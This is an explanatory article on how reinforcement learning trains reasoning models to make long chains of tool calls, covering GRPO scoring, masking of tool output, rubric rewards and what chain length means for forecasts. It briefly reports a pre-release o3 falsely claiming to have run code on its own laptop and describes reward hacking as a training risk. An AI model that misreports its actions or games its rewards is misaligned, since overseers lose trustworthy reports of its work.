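# Reinforcement learning for long chains of tool calls: how reasoning models are trained for it, and what it implies for capability trends

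## What is a chain of tool calls, and when did models begin to be trained for it?

A chain of tool calls is the series of requests an AI model makes to outside software, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or a file editor, while working on one task. Since 2025, the developers of the most capable models have used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to make models better at this. Some now report single tasks that take hundreds or even thousands of requests. Forecasters of AI progress care about these reports because a system that can act for that long without help might be able to take over long pieces of human work.

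A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers; OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts its 2024 model o1 as its first. Neither can look anything up or do anything to a computer on its own. Nathan Lambert's 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* gives two examples of requests that a model can't reliably handle alone. One is to name the current president, who may have changed since the model was trained, though a single search would find the answer. The other is to sort and rename the papers in a downloads folder, which text alone can't do because something has to move the files.

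Tool calls get around both problems. The model, which only ever produces text, writes a structured request containing a tool's name and the details the tool needs. The software around the model, known as the harness, finds the request, executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Lambert writes the whole loop in about a dozen lines of code, which send the text so far to the model, return the reply to the user if it contains no tool call, and otherwise run each call, append the results and repeat. The harness determines which tools exist, what they may access or change, and how much of the earlier text the model still sees, so Lambert treats a benchmark score as belonging to a model and a harness together. Every model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once, and each tool result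 uses up some of it.

### One chain, step by step

When OpenAI (2025) announced its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it gave the example of a user who asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. According to OpenAI, the model can search for public utility data, write Python code to build a forecast, produce a graph and explain the main factors behind the prediction. OpenAI published only that outline, so the details below, such as the disappointing first search, are illustrative.

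1. The context window holds the question and a list of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning (a comparison needs last summer's consumption and recent figures for this year) and then a search request. The harness runs the search and adds the results.
2. The results cover last year only. The model notes the gap and issues a second, narrower search, which turns up monthly figures for the current year.
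3. The model writes a short Python program that fits a forecast to the figures. The harness runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and returns the numbers.
4. A second Python program draws the graph.

The model then writes its explanation. This last reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends and the user gets an answer.

Each numbered item is a step, meaning one round of reasoning, tool call and result. The trajectory is the complete record, including the reasoning and everything the tools returned. The chain length is the number of tool calls made without human input, which here is four. This example also has four steps, but if the model had sent both searches at once, the same four calls would have taken three steps. Some developers count steps, others count calls, and many call steps "turns", so two published figures can differ even when the systems did the same thing.

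A fixed script could run one search and one calculation, but in the example the model tried a different search because the first had failed. OpenAI similarly says its models can search several times and change course based on the results.

Two broad training methods can get a model to behave like this, imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, people or other models record good trajectories, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like them. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* also counts the first and largest stage of training as imitation, because the model learns to imitate human authors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to good scores more likely and whatever led to bad scores less likely. This requires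 a way to judge the outcome, but nobody has to supply a correct trajectory. In the California case, a scorer that checked only the forecast could still reinforce the habit of searching again when the first results contain too little information.

### Before 2025: mostly prompting and imitation

Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on tool use before 2025. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could take up to 100 actions, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. It first learned to imitate around 6,000 recordings of humans using the same browser. The team then collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning.

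The gain was small, with human judges preferring the largest reinforcement-trained model to the imitation-only model 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A cruder method, which generated 64 answers with the imitation-only model and kept the one with the highest predicted score, did better. Judges preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to this method brought no significant benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of the models they chose for their main evaluation. One explanation they suggest is that the web is unpredictable, and a system with 64 tries can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.

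The next approach to catch on required no training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted an already trained model, Google's PaLM-540B, with one to six worked examples. Each example was a human-written trajectory that alternated between thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern. For questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the model had three actions: search for an entry, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer.

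These chains were very short. Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, and at five on the fact-checking set FEVER, because they found that more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the correct HotpotQA trajectories used all seven steps. With access to Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9% on FEVER, against 56.3% for reasoning without tools, but it scored slightly lower on HotpotQA, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of failed HotpotQA runs, the researchers attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, which included runs in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. Another 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful.

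At the time, prompting looked more effective than training. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct beat earlier systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. It used only one or two examples, while those systems had needed thousands of training tasks or more. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed much of that success to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. In its experiments, even replacing words with synonyms could reduce performance. If that is right, this kind of prompting scales badly to long and varied work, because someone would have to write a closely matching example for every task in advance.

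Yao and colleagues had already found that their smaller models did badly when prompted in the ReAct format. But after supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation) on just 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods they compared. They suggested combining ReAct with reinforcement learning next.

### Deep research and o3

OpenAI took that step in its products in early 2025. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025), announced on January 23, described a model that operates a computer through the buttons, menus and text fields on its screen, and credited reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning. Ten days later, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes a report. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had trained the system by "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", with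 the methods it had used for o1, and that a run took between 5 and 30 minutes.

"End-to-end" training covers the whole run, from the first search to the finished report. In an alternative design, engineers would join separate components with hand-written rules. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python by practising on browsing tasks that OpenAI had built for its training. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Another reasoning model graded both kinds. In *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Sequoia Capital's interview with product leads Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, the team predicted that reinforcement learning on top of existing models would probably be critical to building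 the most powerful agents, which are systems that act through tools.

Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI released more generally on April 16, 2025. OpenAI said it had trained both o3 and o4-mini to use tools through reinforcement learning, which taught them when to use a tool as well as how. In the launch video, one researcher claimed that the model had picked up strategies such as checking an answer twice without anyone training it to use them. Outsiders could not verify this because OpenAI did not release the training data. Lambert considers o3 a direct successor to ReAct that interleaves reasoning and action in the same way, scaled up with reinforcement learning. The research literature moved in the same direction, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a September 2025 survey, drew on more than five hundred recent works.

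Early users noticed a change. The blogger thezvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, thought that o3 was at its best when stringing tools together and persisting. The same post reports that a group called Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 without any tool for running code, and that in 71 of the test conversations o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. A count of tool calls is therefore reliable only if it comes from the harness's log, not from the model's account of what it did.

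### "Like 600 tool calls in a row"

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had watched o3 make "like 600 tool calls in a row" on one very difficult problem. The quote is from *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, Coconote's automatic transcript of the launch video. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the newsletter Forward Future attributes the sentence to Brockman.

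Brockman offered only an anecdote. He did not name the task or the tools, or say how often o3 ran that long or how often such runs succeeded. He described o3 as "trying to solve" the problem, so even this run may not have succeeded. Forward Future nevertheless changed the remark to "over 600 different tool calls" and called it a qualitative leap.

OpenAI's other statements suggest that the 600-call run was far from typical. According to its written announcement, an answer usually takes less than a minute, and 600 calls in a minute would mean ten every second. Later in the same video, a presenter gave lower figures for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. On it, o3 works in a container (a sandbox with the project's code already loaded), and it averaged 37 interactions with the container per task, sometimes needing more than 100. In one example, the model fixed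 a bug in how the mathematics library SymPy prints a formula. It reproduced the bug, read through the code, found that a class inherited from the wrong parent, applied a patch and ran a test to confirm the fix. This took 22 interactions and 16,000 tokens, which the presenter described as on the short side.

These figures are much more informative than the figure of 600 calls, because they come with a named set of tasks and an average. They also make the 600 a little puzzling, since at the number of tokens per call in the SymPy example, 600 calls would take roughly 440,000 tokens, well above the 256,000-token limit OpenAI set for its SWE-bench runs. The calls may have been much shorter, or the harness may have dropped older material along the way.

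Little time remains to investigate the run, because OpenAI removed o3 from ChatGPT on August 26, 2026 (Park, 2026, *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today*), and its deprecation schedule has the model shutting down for developers on December 11. Even with access to o3, nobody outside the company could have repeated the run without the name of the task.

Forecasters still took notice, understandably, because six hundred consecutive actions sounds like long-horizon agency, the ability to carry long projects through without supervision. Much of the disagreement about how soon AI could transform the economy, or AI research itself, is over whether systems can do this. In a LessWrong discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, published by a research organisation that measures the length of task AI systems can complete, one commenter listed "long-horizon agency" among the questions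 on which short timelines depend.

But a chain can be long for trivial reasons. Checking one fact about each of 600 companies takes at least 600 searches if each search covers one company, but these are 600 small tasks that could run in parallel. A model stuck in the kind of loop that Yao and colleagues found in 2022 also keeps making calls until it reaches the harness's limit. Conversely, a single call can start a program that does hours of work.

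Forecasters who want evidence of long autonomous work have tended to look at which tasks models can complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from 2026, bases its argument on 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours by METR's estimates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. This argument doesn't depend on how many tool calls the model made. To use chain length as similar evidence, forecasters would have to show that chains get longer as tasks require more human work, and that long chains tend to end in success.

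## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to use tools?

Reinforcement learning rarely rewards length itself, so chains of tool calls grow during training mainly when longer attempts tend to score better. Developers repeat the cycle of attempts and scoring hundreds of times, and each round slightly changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes).

### One training cycle

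Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning can't reward valid tool calls if the model never writes any. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) taught a model to solve maths problems with a code interpreter, which runs short programs. They started with written solutions, used an automated process to replace the hand calculations with programs and their output, and discarded examples with wrong final answers. They then trained the model on the remaining examples for two passes. Some models skip this stage. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero without any fine-tuning on examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

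Next, the model attempts the same task several times. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. One might write a program straight away, while another reasons for a page first and makes an arithmetic mistake. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rates each attempt against the others in the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used 64 attempts per question.

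The tool calls actually run during these rollouts. In ReTool, a sandbox runs each program as soon as the model finishes writing it and returns the output, or the error message if the program crashed. The error messages are useful for training because a model can only learn to repair broken code if it sees what went wrong.

A scorer then grades the end result. Feng and colleagues gave an attempt +1 if its final answer matched the known one and −1 otherwise. They gave no extra points for code that ran without errors, partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model collects points without doing the task. With such points, a model could learn to write useless programs just because they run without errors.

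### From scores to an update

The training software now has to turn the scores into a change in the model. In GRPO, the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean.

Suppose a model attempts a task 8 times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. Two scores are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

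Every call in an attempt shares that attempt's value, as does every piece of reasoning. If a successful attempt included a useless search, training reinforces the search at +1.73 along with everything else. An excellent search in a failed attempt gets −0.58. The method still works because a useful call should turn up in successful attempts more often than in failed ones, so the errors tend to cancel out over many groups. (With hundreds of calls in each attempt, the useful ones become much harder to pick out.)

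A success gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO's estimate varies with the group size, the diversity of the scores and the way the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation, as statisticians often do for samples, would change the advantages above to +1.62 and −0.54. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists some later variants of the method. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages +0.75 and −0.25, and DAPO drops tasks on which no attempt succeeded.

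In the last stage, the software updates the model. For each token the model wrote, it divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model made the attempt. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the parameters to increase the result, so tokens from successful attempts become more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely. A limit on the ratio keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. With a limit of 20%, a token from a successful attempt that started at a probability of 0.50 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.60. *AgentMath* (2025) applies this calculation to whole tool-use trajectories and averages over the tokens in each one. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

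GRPO was meant to simplify an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which ReTool uses. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and compares the actual score with that prediction instead of a group average. Different calls in one attempt can therefore get different advantages, but the critic is typically about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

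### Why the update leaves out tool output

A trajectory contains text the model did not write. If a 15-token search query returns a 2,000-token web page, over 99% of the tokens in that exchange come from the web. The model has to read the page to choose its next call, but training it on the page would be a mistake.

The usual solution is a mask, a list that marks which tokens count in the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that the model's thoughts, tool calls and final answer count, while tool results and retrieved passages do not. Masked text stays in the context window, where the model can still use it.

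*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, the model would learn to predict the rows that the database returned and get credit for memorising them, and the update would include many tokens that the model never chose. Those tokens would also be assigned the attempt's advantage, so a successful attempt would reinforce whatever text was on the pages it found, and a failed attempt would make the model less likely to write that text, even if it was accurate.

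*Tool-Star* (2025) tested this by removing the mask while training a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools, and the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier single-tool experiments and suggests that feedback from several tools may make training much less stable. One ablation on a small model doesn't show how much damage removing the mask would do elsewhere, but the mask adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to omit it.

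### ReTool as a controlled demonstration

ReTool is useful mainly because Feng and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with and without a tool. One copy had a code interpreter, and the other could only write text. Both started with supervised fine-tuning on suitable examples. To average out luck, the researchers tested each model 32 times on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

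On the 2024 exam, the copy with the interpreter scored 67.0% after 400 training steps, and the text-only copy scored 40.0% after 1,080. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 49.3% and 36.7%. (A training step is one update of the model and has nothing to do with the steps in a chain.)

The absolute scores are out of date. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, list a newer and smaller Qwen model at 93.3% on the 2024 exam before any training of their own. The gap between the two copies is still informative, but it combines the effect of training with the effect of having an interpreter during the exam. The text-only copy had no interpreter, so some of its deficit could come from arithmetic errors that a calculator would have prevented.

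A third copy, which had the interpreter and the supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, helps to separate them. It scored 40.9% on the 2024 exam and 34.5% on the 2025 exam, about the same as the text-only copy, so the tool and examples of its use were not enough to explain the result. Reinforcement learning added 26 points on the 2024 exam and 15 on the 2025 exam. The comparison of training steps is weaker evidence, because a step that involves running code may not take the same amount of compute as one that doesn't.

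The model's behaviour changed during training as well:

- It wrote code for nearly 98% of the questions by the end, and its programs were almost five times as long as at the start.
- It began to use code earlier in its answers.
- Its answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute mostly to programs replacing long calculations.

More surprisingly, the model corrected its own broken code, although the researchers say the training data included no examples of this. In one case, a program crashed because it called a function that the interpreter could not find. The model wrote "Oops", noted that the functions had to be defined in the same scope, and produced a version that ran.

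It's unclear how new this ability was. Feng and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often it occurred by looking for words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. By this estimate, self-correction peaked early in training and then declined as the model made fewer mistakes. The same pattern would appear if the model already corrected itself in ordinary reasoning and carried that habit over to code. Either way, reinforcement learning trained the model to use error messages without demonstrations.

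The experiment also provides little evidence about long chains, because each trajectory had to fit into about 16,000 tokens. Most of the work was mathematics, though the conference version of *ReTool* (2026) adds tests with a web search tool, on which the method beat earlier systems built on the same model.

### Partial credit or pass-or-fail?

Pass-or-fail scoring suited ReTool because the model already solved about 40% of the 2024 exam when reinforcement learning began. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If the model solves a task only 2% of the time, about 85% of groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO.

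One remedy is to give partial credit. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) at Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tried this in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*. They used 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email clients and customer databases, each with a rubric that listed what a good attempt should do. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each item as passed or failed, and the reward was the fraction of essential items passed. To save computation, the team trained Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

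MCP Atlas is a benchmark in which a model has to find the right tools for a request, call them in a sensible order and decide when to stop. Training raised the share of tasks on which the model scored at least 0.75 from 7.7% to 17.3%, and the share on which it scored at least 0.50 from 15.8% to 31.9%. Before training, the model often reached the step limit without finishing, but afterwards it usually ended the task itself and repeated fewer calls.

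Rubrics can let a model learn from a task that none of its attempts complete. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a task with five essential items, with two attempts passing one item, four passing two, and two passing three. Pass-or-fail scoring gives all eight attempts a zero, so there is no update. With a rubric, the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.141. The two best attempts get an advantage of +1.41, the two worst get −1.41, and the middle four get zero.

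However, a rubric does not solve the problem of shared credit. Dumitru and colleagues publish a 14-call trajectory for a request about billing complaints and customer satisfaction. The model retrieved the billing tickets and looked up when a commenter had last logged in, though the comment was apparently from the wrong ticket. It then used a stock market tool for the satisfaction question, twice requesting a year of share prices. It answered that billing tickets had fallen by 100%, but the correct solution counts 15 in November alone. If a rubric gives this attempt some credit for the ticket lookups, GRPO assigns the resulting advantage to the share price requests too. Dumitru and colleagues write that the model learns which calls were relevant, but it can only learn this by comparing many attempts.

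They also claim that the rubric gave a much richer signal than pass-or-fail scoring would have. This is plausible, but they report no pass-or-fail run for comparison, and the article also advertises Scale's dataset. Since MCP Atlas grades with rubrics too, some of the gain could come from training with that style of grading.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence from a Tencent project that trained a much larger Qwen model to work through a Linux command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, training with a pass-or-fail reward raised the original model's score from 43.8% to 47.2%. The team then gave a twentieth of a point for each automated test that the model's work passed, and two runs with this reward reached 59.9% and 64.0%. These runs started from a model that scored 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning, so they gained 10.5 and 14.6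 points, compared with 3.4 for the pass-or-fail run. Because they also used different tasks and a critic with prior training, as well as the better starting model, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from partial credit.

Partial credit can also make attempts grow uncontrollably longer, as Yang and colleagues found when they rewarded a smaller model for the number of tests passed. This did not happen in their main run, where the average attempt roughly doubled in length and then levelled off.

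### What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

*DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into a single formula. Both adjust the probability of each token in some text, by an amount that depends on a weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed set of good examples and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the model's own latest attempts and the weight depends on the advantage, which can be negative. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the model's own mistakes less likely, while supervised fine-tuning only makes the good examples more likely.

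Training on the model's latest attempts seems to help even without negative weights. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning a small model on correct answers from its starting version with fine-tuning it on correct answers it produced as training went on. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the model that learned from its current answers was clearly ahead later.

ReTool and T1 each report a model's scores before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning, which shows how much each stage added.

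| Experiment and test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Share of the gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 40.9 | 67.0 | 65% |
| Feng and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 11.9 | 34.5 | 49.3 | 40% |
| Yang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 | 72% |
| Yang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 | 54% |
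| Yang and colleagues, Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 48% |

(The last row gives average partial credit, and the others give the percentage of tasks solved.)

Reinforcement learning contributed in every case, but its share varies from two fifths to almost three quarters. On the test with the longest tasks, imitation contributed slightly more. The 72% slightly overstates reinforcement learning's share, because the 64.0% comes from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) that Yang and colleagues evaluated on that benchmark. Better imitation data could have changed all these shares.

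TerminalHorizon, a system from Zou and colleagues that uses supervised fine-tuning alone, is an example of what better data can do. It generates command-line tasks based on professional work and tests each one on an agent that took no part in building it. If the agent's attempt reveals that the task's files already contain part of the solution, such as a function the agent was meant to write, the system rebuilds the task. It then lengthens the task by adding requirements that depend on the earlier results.

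A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each of the 1,535 tasks twice, and the team kept 2,852 trajectories, which averaged 52.8 steps. On samples from nine other open datasets, the same model averaged between about 4 and 16 steps. Fine-tuning on the long trajectories raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 46.8% to 60.7%. On the older version 2.0, its score rose from 41.6% to 55.8%, though the 41.6% comes from the official model card. The fine-tuned model also beat the 52.8% scored by a model trained on 32,000 trajectories from another dataset. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, its pass rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.

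The gain of nearly 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is close to the 14.6 points that T1 gained from reinforcement learning. The starting models and test settings differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the gain shows that a model can get better at long tasks without reinforcement learning of its own.

In one demonstration with a 12-hour limit, the original model stopped after 12 minutes because its solution did well on a measure it had invented. The fine-tuned model kept working, found that its own measures missed part of the problem, and ended with a score 27% higher. It had apparently learned some persistence by imitation, though this is a single case that the researchers chose to show.

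TerminalHorizon does not show where the teacher model's ability came from. DeepSeek has used reinforcement learning in its reasoning models since R1, so the fine-tuned model may have learned by imitation what its teacher learned through reinforcement learning. Imitating a stronger model is an excellent way to catch up with it. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to imitate, although it can still filter and reuse its own model's best attempts.

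The teacher passed only 50% of a sample of 100 of these tasks, yet the team kept 93% of its trajectories. If the sample is representative, many of the examples must show attempts that did not fully succeed. Supervised fine-tuning reinforces all of them equally, whereas reinforcement learning would have given the worst ones negative weights.

Training a model to imitate more of each long trajectory does not always help. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each teacher trajectory a model learned from. Models trained only on short openings gave up too early, while those trained on very long stretches persisted too long. Learning from the first 12,000 tokens solved more tasks than learning from 16,000. Choosing which long continuations to learn from worked better than using them all, and raised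 the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Zou and colleagues did not find that gains levelled off, but they varied the number of trajectories, not how much of each they used.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee good stopping decisions either. The model in the Scale Labs experiment learned to finish, but T1 ran out of time on six tasks without solving them, after taking between 164 and 473 steps on each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took between 6 and 40 steps on the same tasks, with more generous settings.

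Developers can combine imitation and reinforcement learning throughout training instead of using imitation only at the start. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that plain reinforcement learning could put too much weight on the tokens that control the format of tool calls, until the calls broke down or progress stalled. Alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning was more stable than applying both at once, at least on the paper's fairly small set of tasks.

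## Why is training harder when a task takes hundreds of calls?

When an attempt contains hundreds of calls, the final score gives less information about each call, successes become rarer, and slow attempts delay the rest. There are also more chances for a tool to fail or for training to collapse. Researchers have remedies for all of these problems but have tested them mostly on small models and on attempts of fewer than 100 calls.

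### One score for hundreds of calls

GRPO gives every call in an attempt the same advantage, so telling useful calls from useless ones takes more attempts when each call has less effect on the result. Suppose a certain kind of search raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. About 200 attempts with the search and 200 without it would be enough to distinguish the effect from luck. If dozens of other calls also affect the result and the search adds only one percentage point, the comparison needs about 20,000 attempts of each kind.

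Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, can reduce this number. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, used them to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose attempts average about 80 steps. One copy of the model, the Searcher, gathers evidence and proposes answers, and separate copies, the Falsifiers, look for evidence against them. The Searcher periodically condenses what it has learned into a summary, and each summary ends a segment of the attempt. FALCA then assigns credit at three levels:

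- The whole attempt gets 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- Each segment gets a share of the credit for the intermediate finding it led up to.
- Each step gets a rating from a larger model, on a scale from harmful to critical.

For example, a question might require the model to identify a company and then its finance chief. If the model finds the company in the third segment and the person in the fifth, and each finding is worth 0.5, the first three segments get 0.17 each and the next two get 0.25 each. Any later segment gets nothing. The advantage of a token combines the three levels:

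$$A = \lambda_{\text{traj}} \frac{R_{\text{traj}}}{\sqrt{K}} + \lambda_{\text{seg}} R_{\text{seg}} + \lambda_{\text{turn}} R_{\text{turn}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of segments, the three $R$ terms are the scores for the attempt, the segment and the step, and the $\lambda$ weights add up to 1. A good search in a failed attempt can now get a positive advantage. But none of the terms can be negative, so a harmful step is reinforced less than a useful one rather than penalized.

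Across five search benchmarks, the model trained this way averaged 64.7, compared with 61.2 for a version trained with GRPO-style advantages and 60.5 for one with supervised fine-tuning alone. GRPO-style training therefore improved on supervised fine-tuning by less than one point, which is fairly strong evidence that a single score teaches little at this length. However, the process rewards may not explain all of the better model's improvement. It also ran about 64 searches per attempt instead of 48, so it may have gained from searching more, and the step ratings may have passed on some of the larger model's judgement. Removing the Falsifiers lowered the average to 52.8, a much larger drop than any change to the rewards caused.

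*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (Agents-A1 Team, 2026) describes a simpler method, used for a 35-billion-parameter agent built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. For tool-calling tasks, the team ranked failed attempts by how close they came to success, measured by the share of rubric items they passed. Each attempt gets its usual pass-or-fail advantage, and each failed attempt also gets half of the advantage calculated by comparing its share with those of the other failed attempts.

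In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, each failure had an advantage of −0.58. If three of the failures passed 80% of the rubric items and three passed 40%, the second comparison gives them +1 and −1 respectively. Adding half of that to the original advantage gives −0.08 for the first three and −1.08 for the others. The successes stay at +1.73 because they passed every item. The second comparison also produces an update when all eight attempts fail.

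Every call within an attempt still shares one value, though. The method's effect is also hard to judge because the team's tool-calling results compare the original model with one that received both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Some other methods evaluate individual steps. GiGPO finds points where different attempts reached a similar state and compares what the model did next in each. Tree-GRPO creates such points by starting several continuations from the same partial attempt. IGPO scores a search by how much its results raise the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

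*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared these three methods with a plain outcome reward, using the same training software and 9,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The comparison covered five combinations of model and tool-call format, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The outcome reward had the best average score in three combinations, and GiGPO and Tree-GRPO had the best in one each. IGPO came within half a point of the outcome reward in one combination but fell almost 16 points behind in another, where the model may have been too weak for its own probabilities to be a useful guide.

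The step-level methods also changed how the models searched. GiGPO gives more credit to actions near the end of an attempt, and its model learned to write better queries but stop sooner. IGPO rewards each informative search, and its model searched almost twice as often as GiGPO's, but about 40% of what it retrieved had already turned up earlier in the attempt.

These results don't necessarily contradict FALCA's. The models in this comparison averaged between one and three searches per question, so credit had to be divided among only a few steps, compared with about 80 for FALCA. Process rewards may become worthwhile only as chains get longer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

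Model size matters too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency where a model uses six search tools to plan a trip. The model succeeds only if its plan meets every requirement, such as the budget, and passes every commonsense check, such as not inventing hotels. Even Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model far larger than those trained in the study, succeeds less than 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,198 successful trajectories, then trained them with GRPO on about 1,000 tasks. They changed one factor at a time, starting with the reward.

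| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Credit for each check passed, plus complete categories and full success | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Credit only for complete categories and full success | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Credit only for full success | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Detailed credit at first, then only for full success | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

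(The figures are success rates on 1,000 test tasks.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that a reward for full success alone is insufficient because it was never the best option, though it was never more than 3.3 points behind the best and came second for two of the three model sizes. Training with the most detailed reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven sets of factual questions outside travel planning, from 41.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 36.7%. With credit only for complete categories and full success, the model averaged 42.9%.

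### When almost every attempt fails

Under pass-or-fail scoring, a group of attempts contributes nothing to training if none of them succeeds. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 92% of groups of eight will contain no success (0.99⁸ = 0.92). Groups of 64 would require eight times as many attempts, and 53% of them would still contain no success. The problem also occurs in practice at less extreme odds. In FALCA's training, all the attempts in a group received the same final score about 66% of the time.

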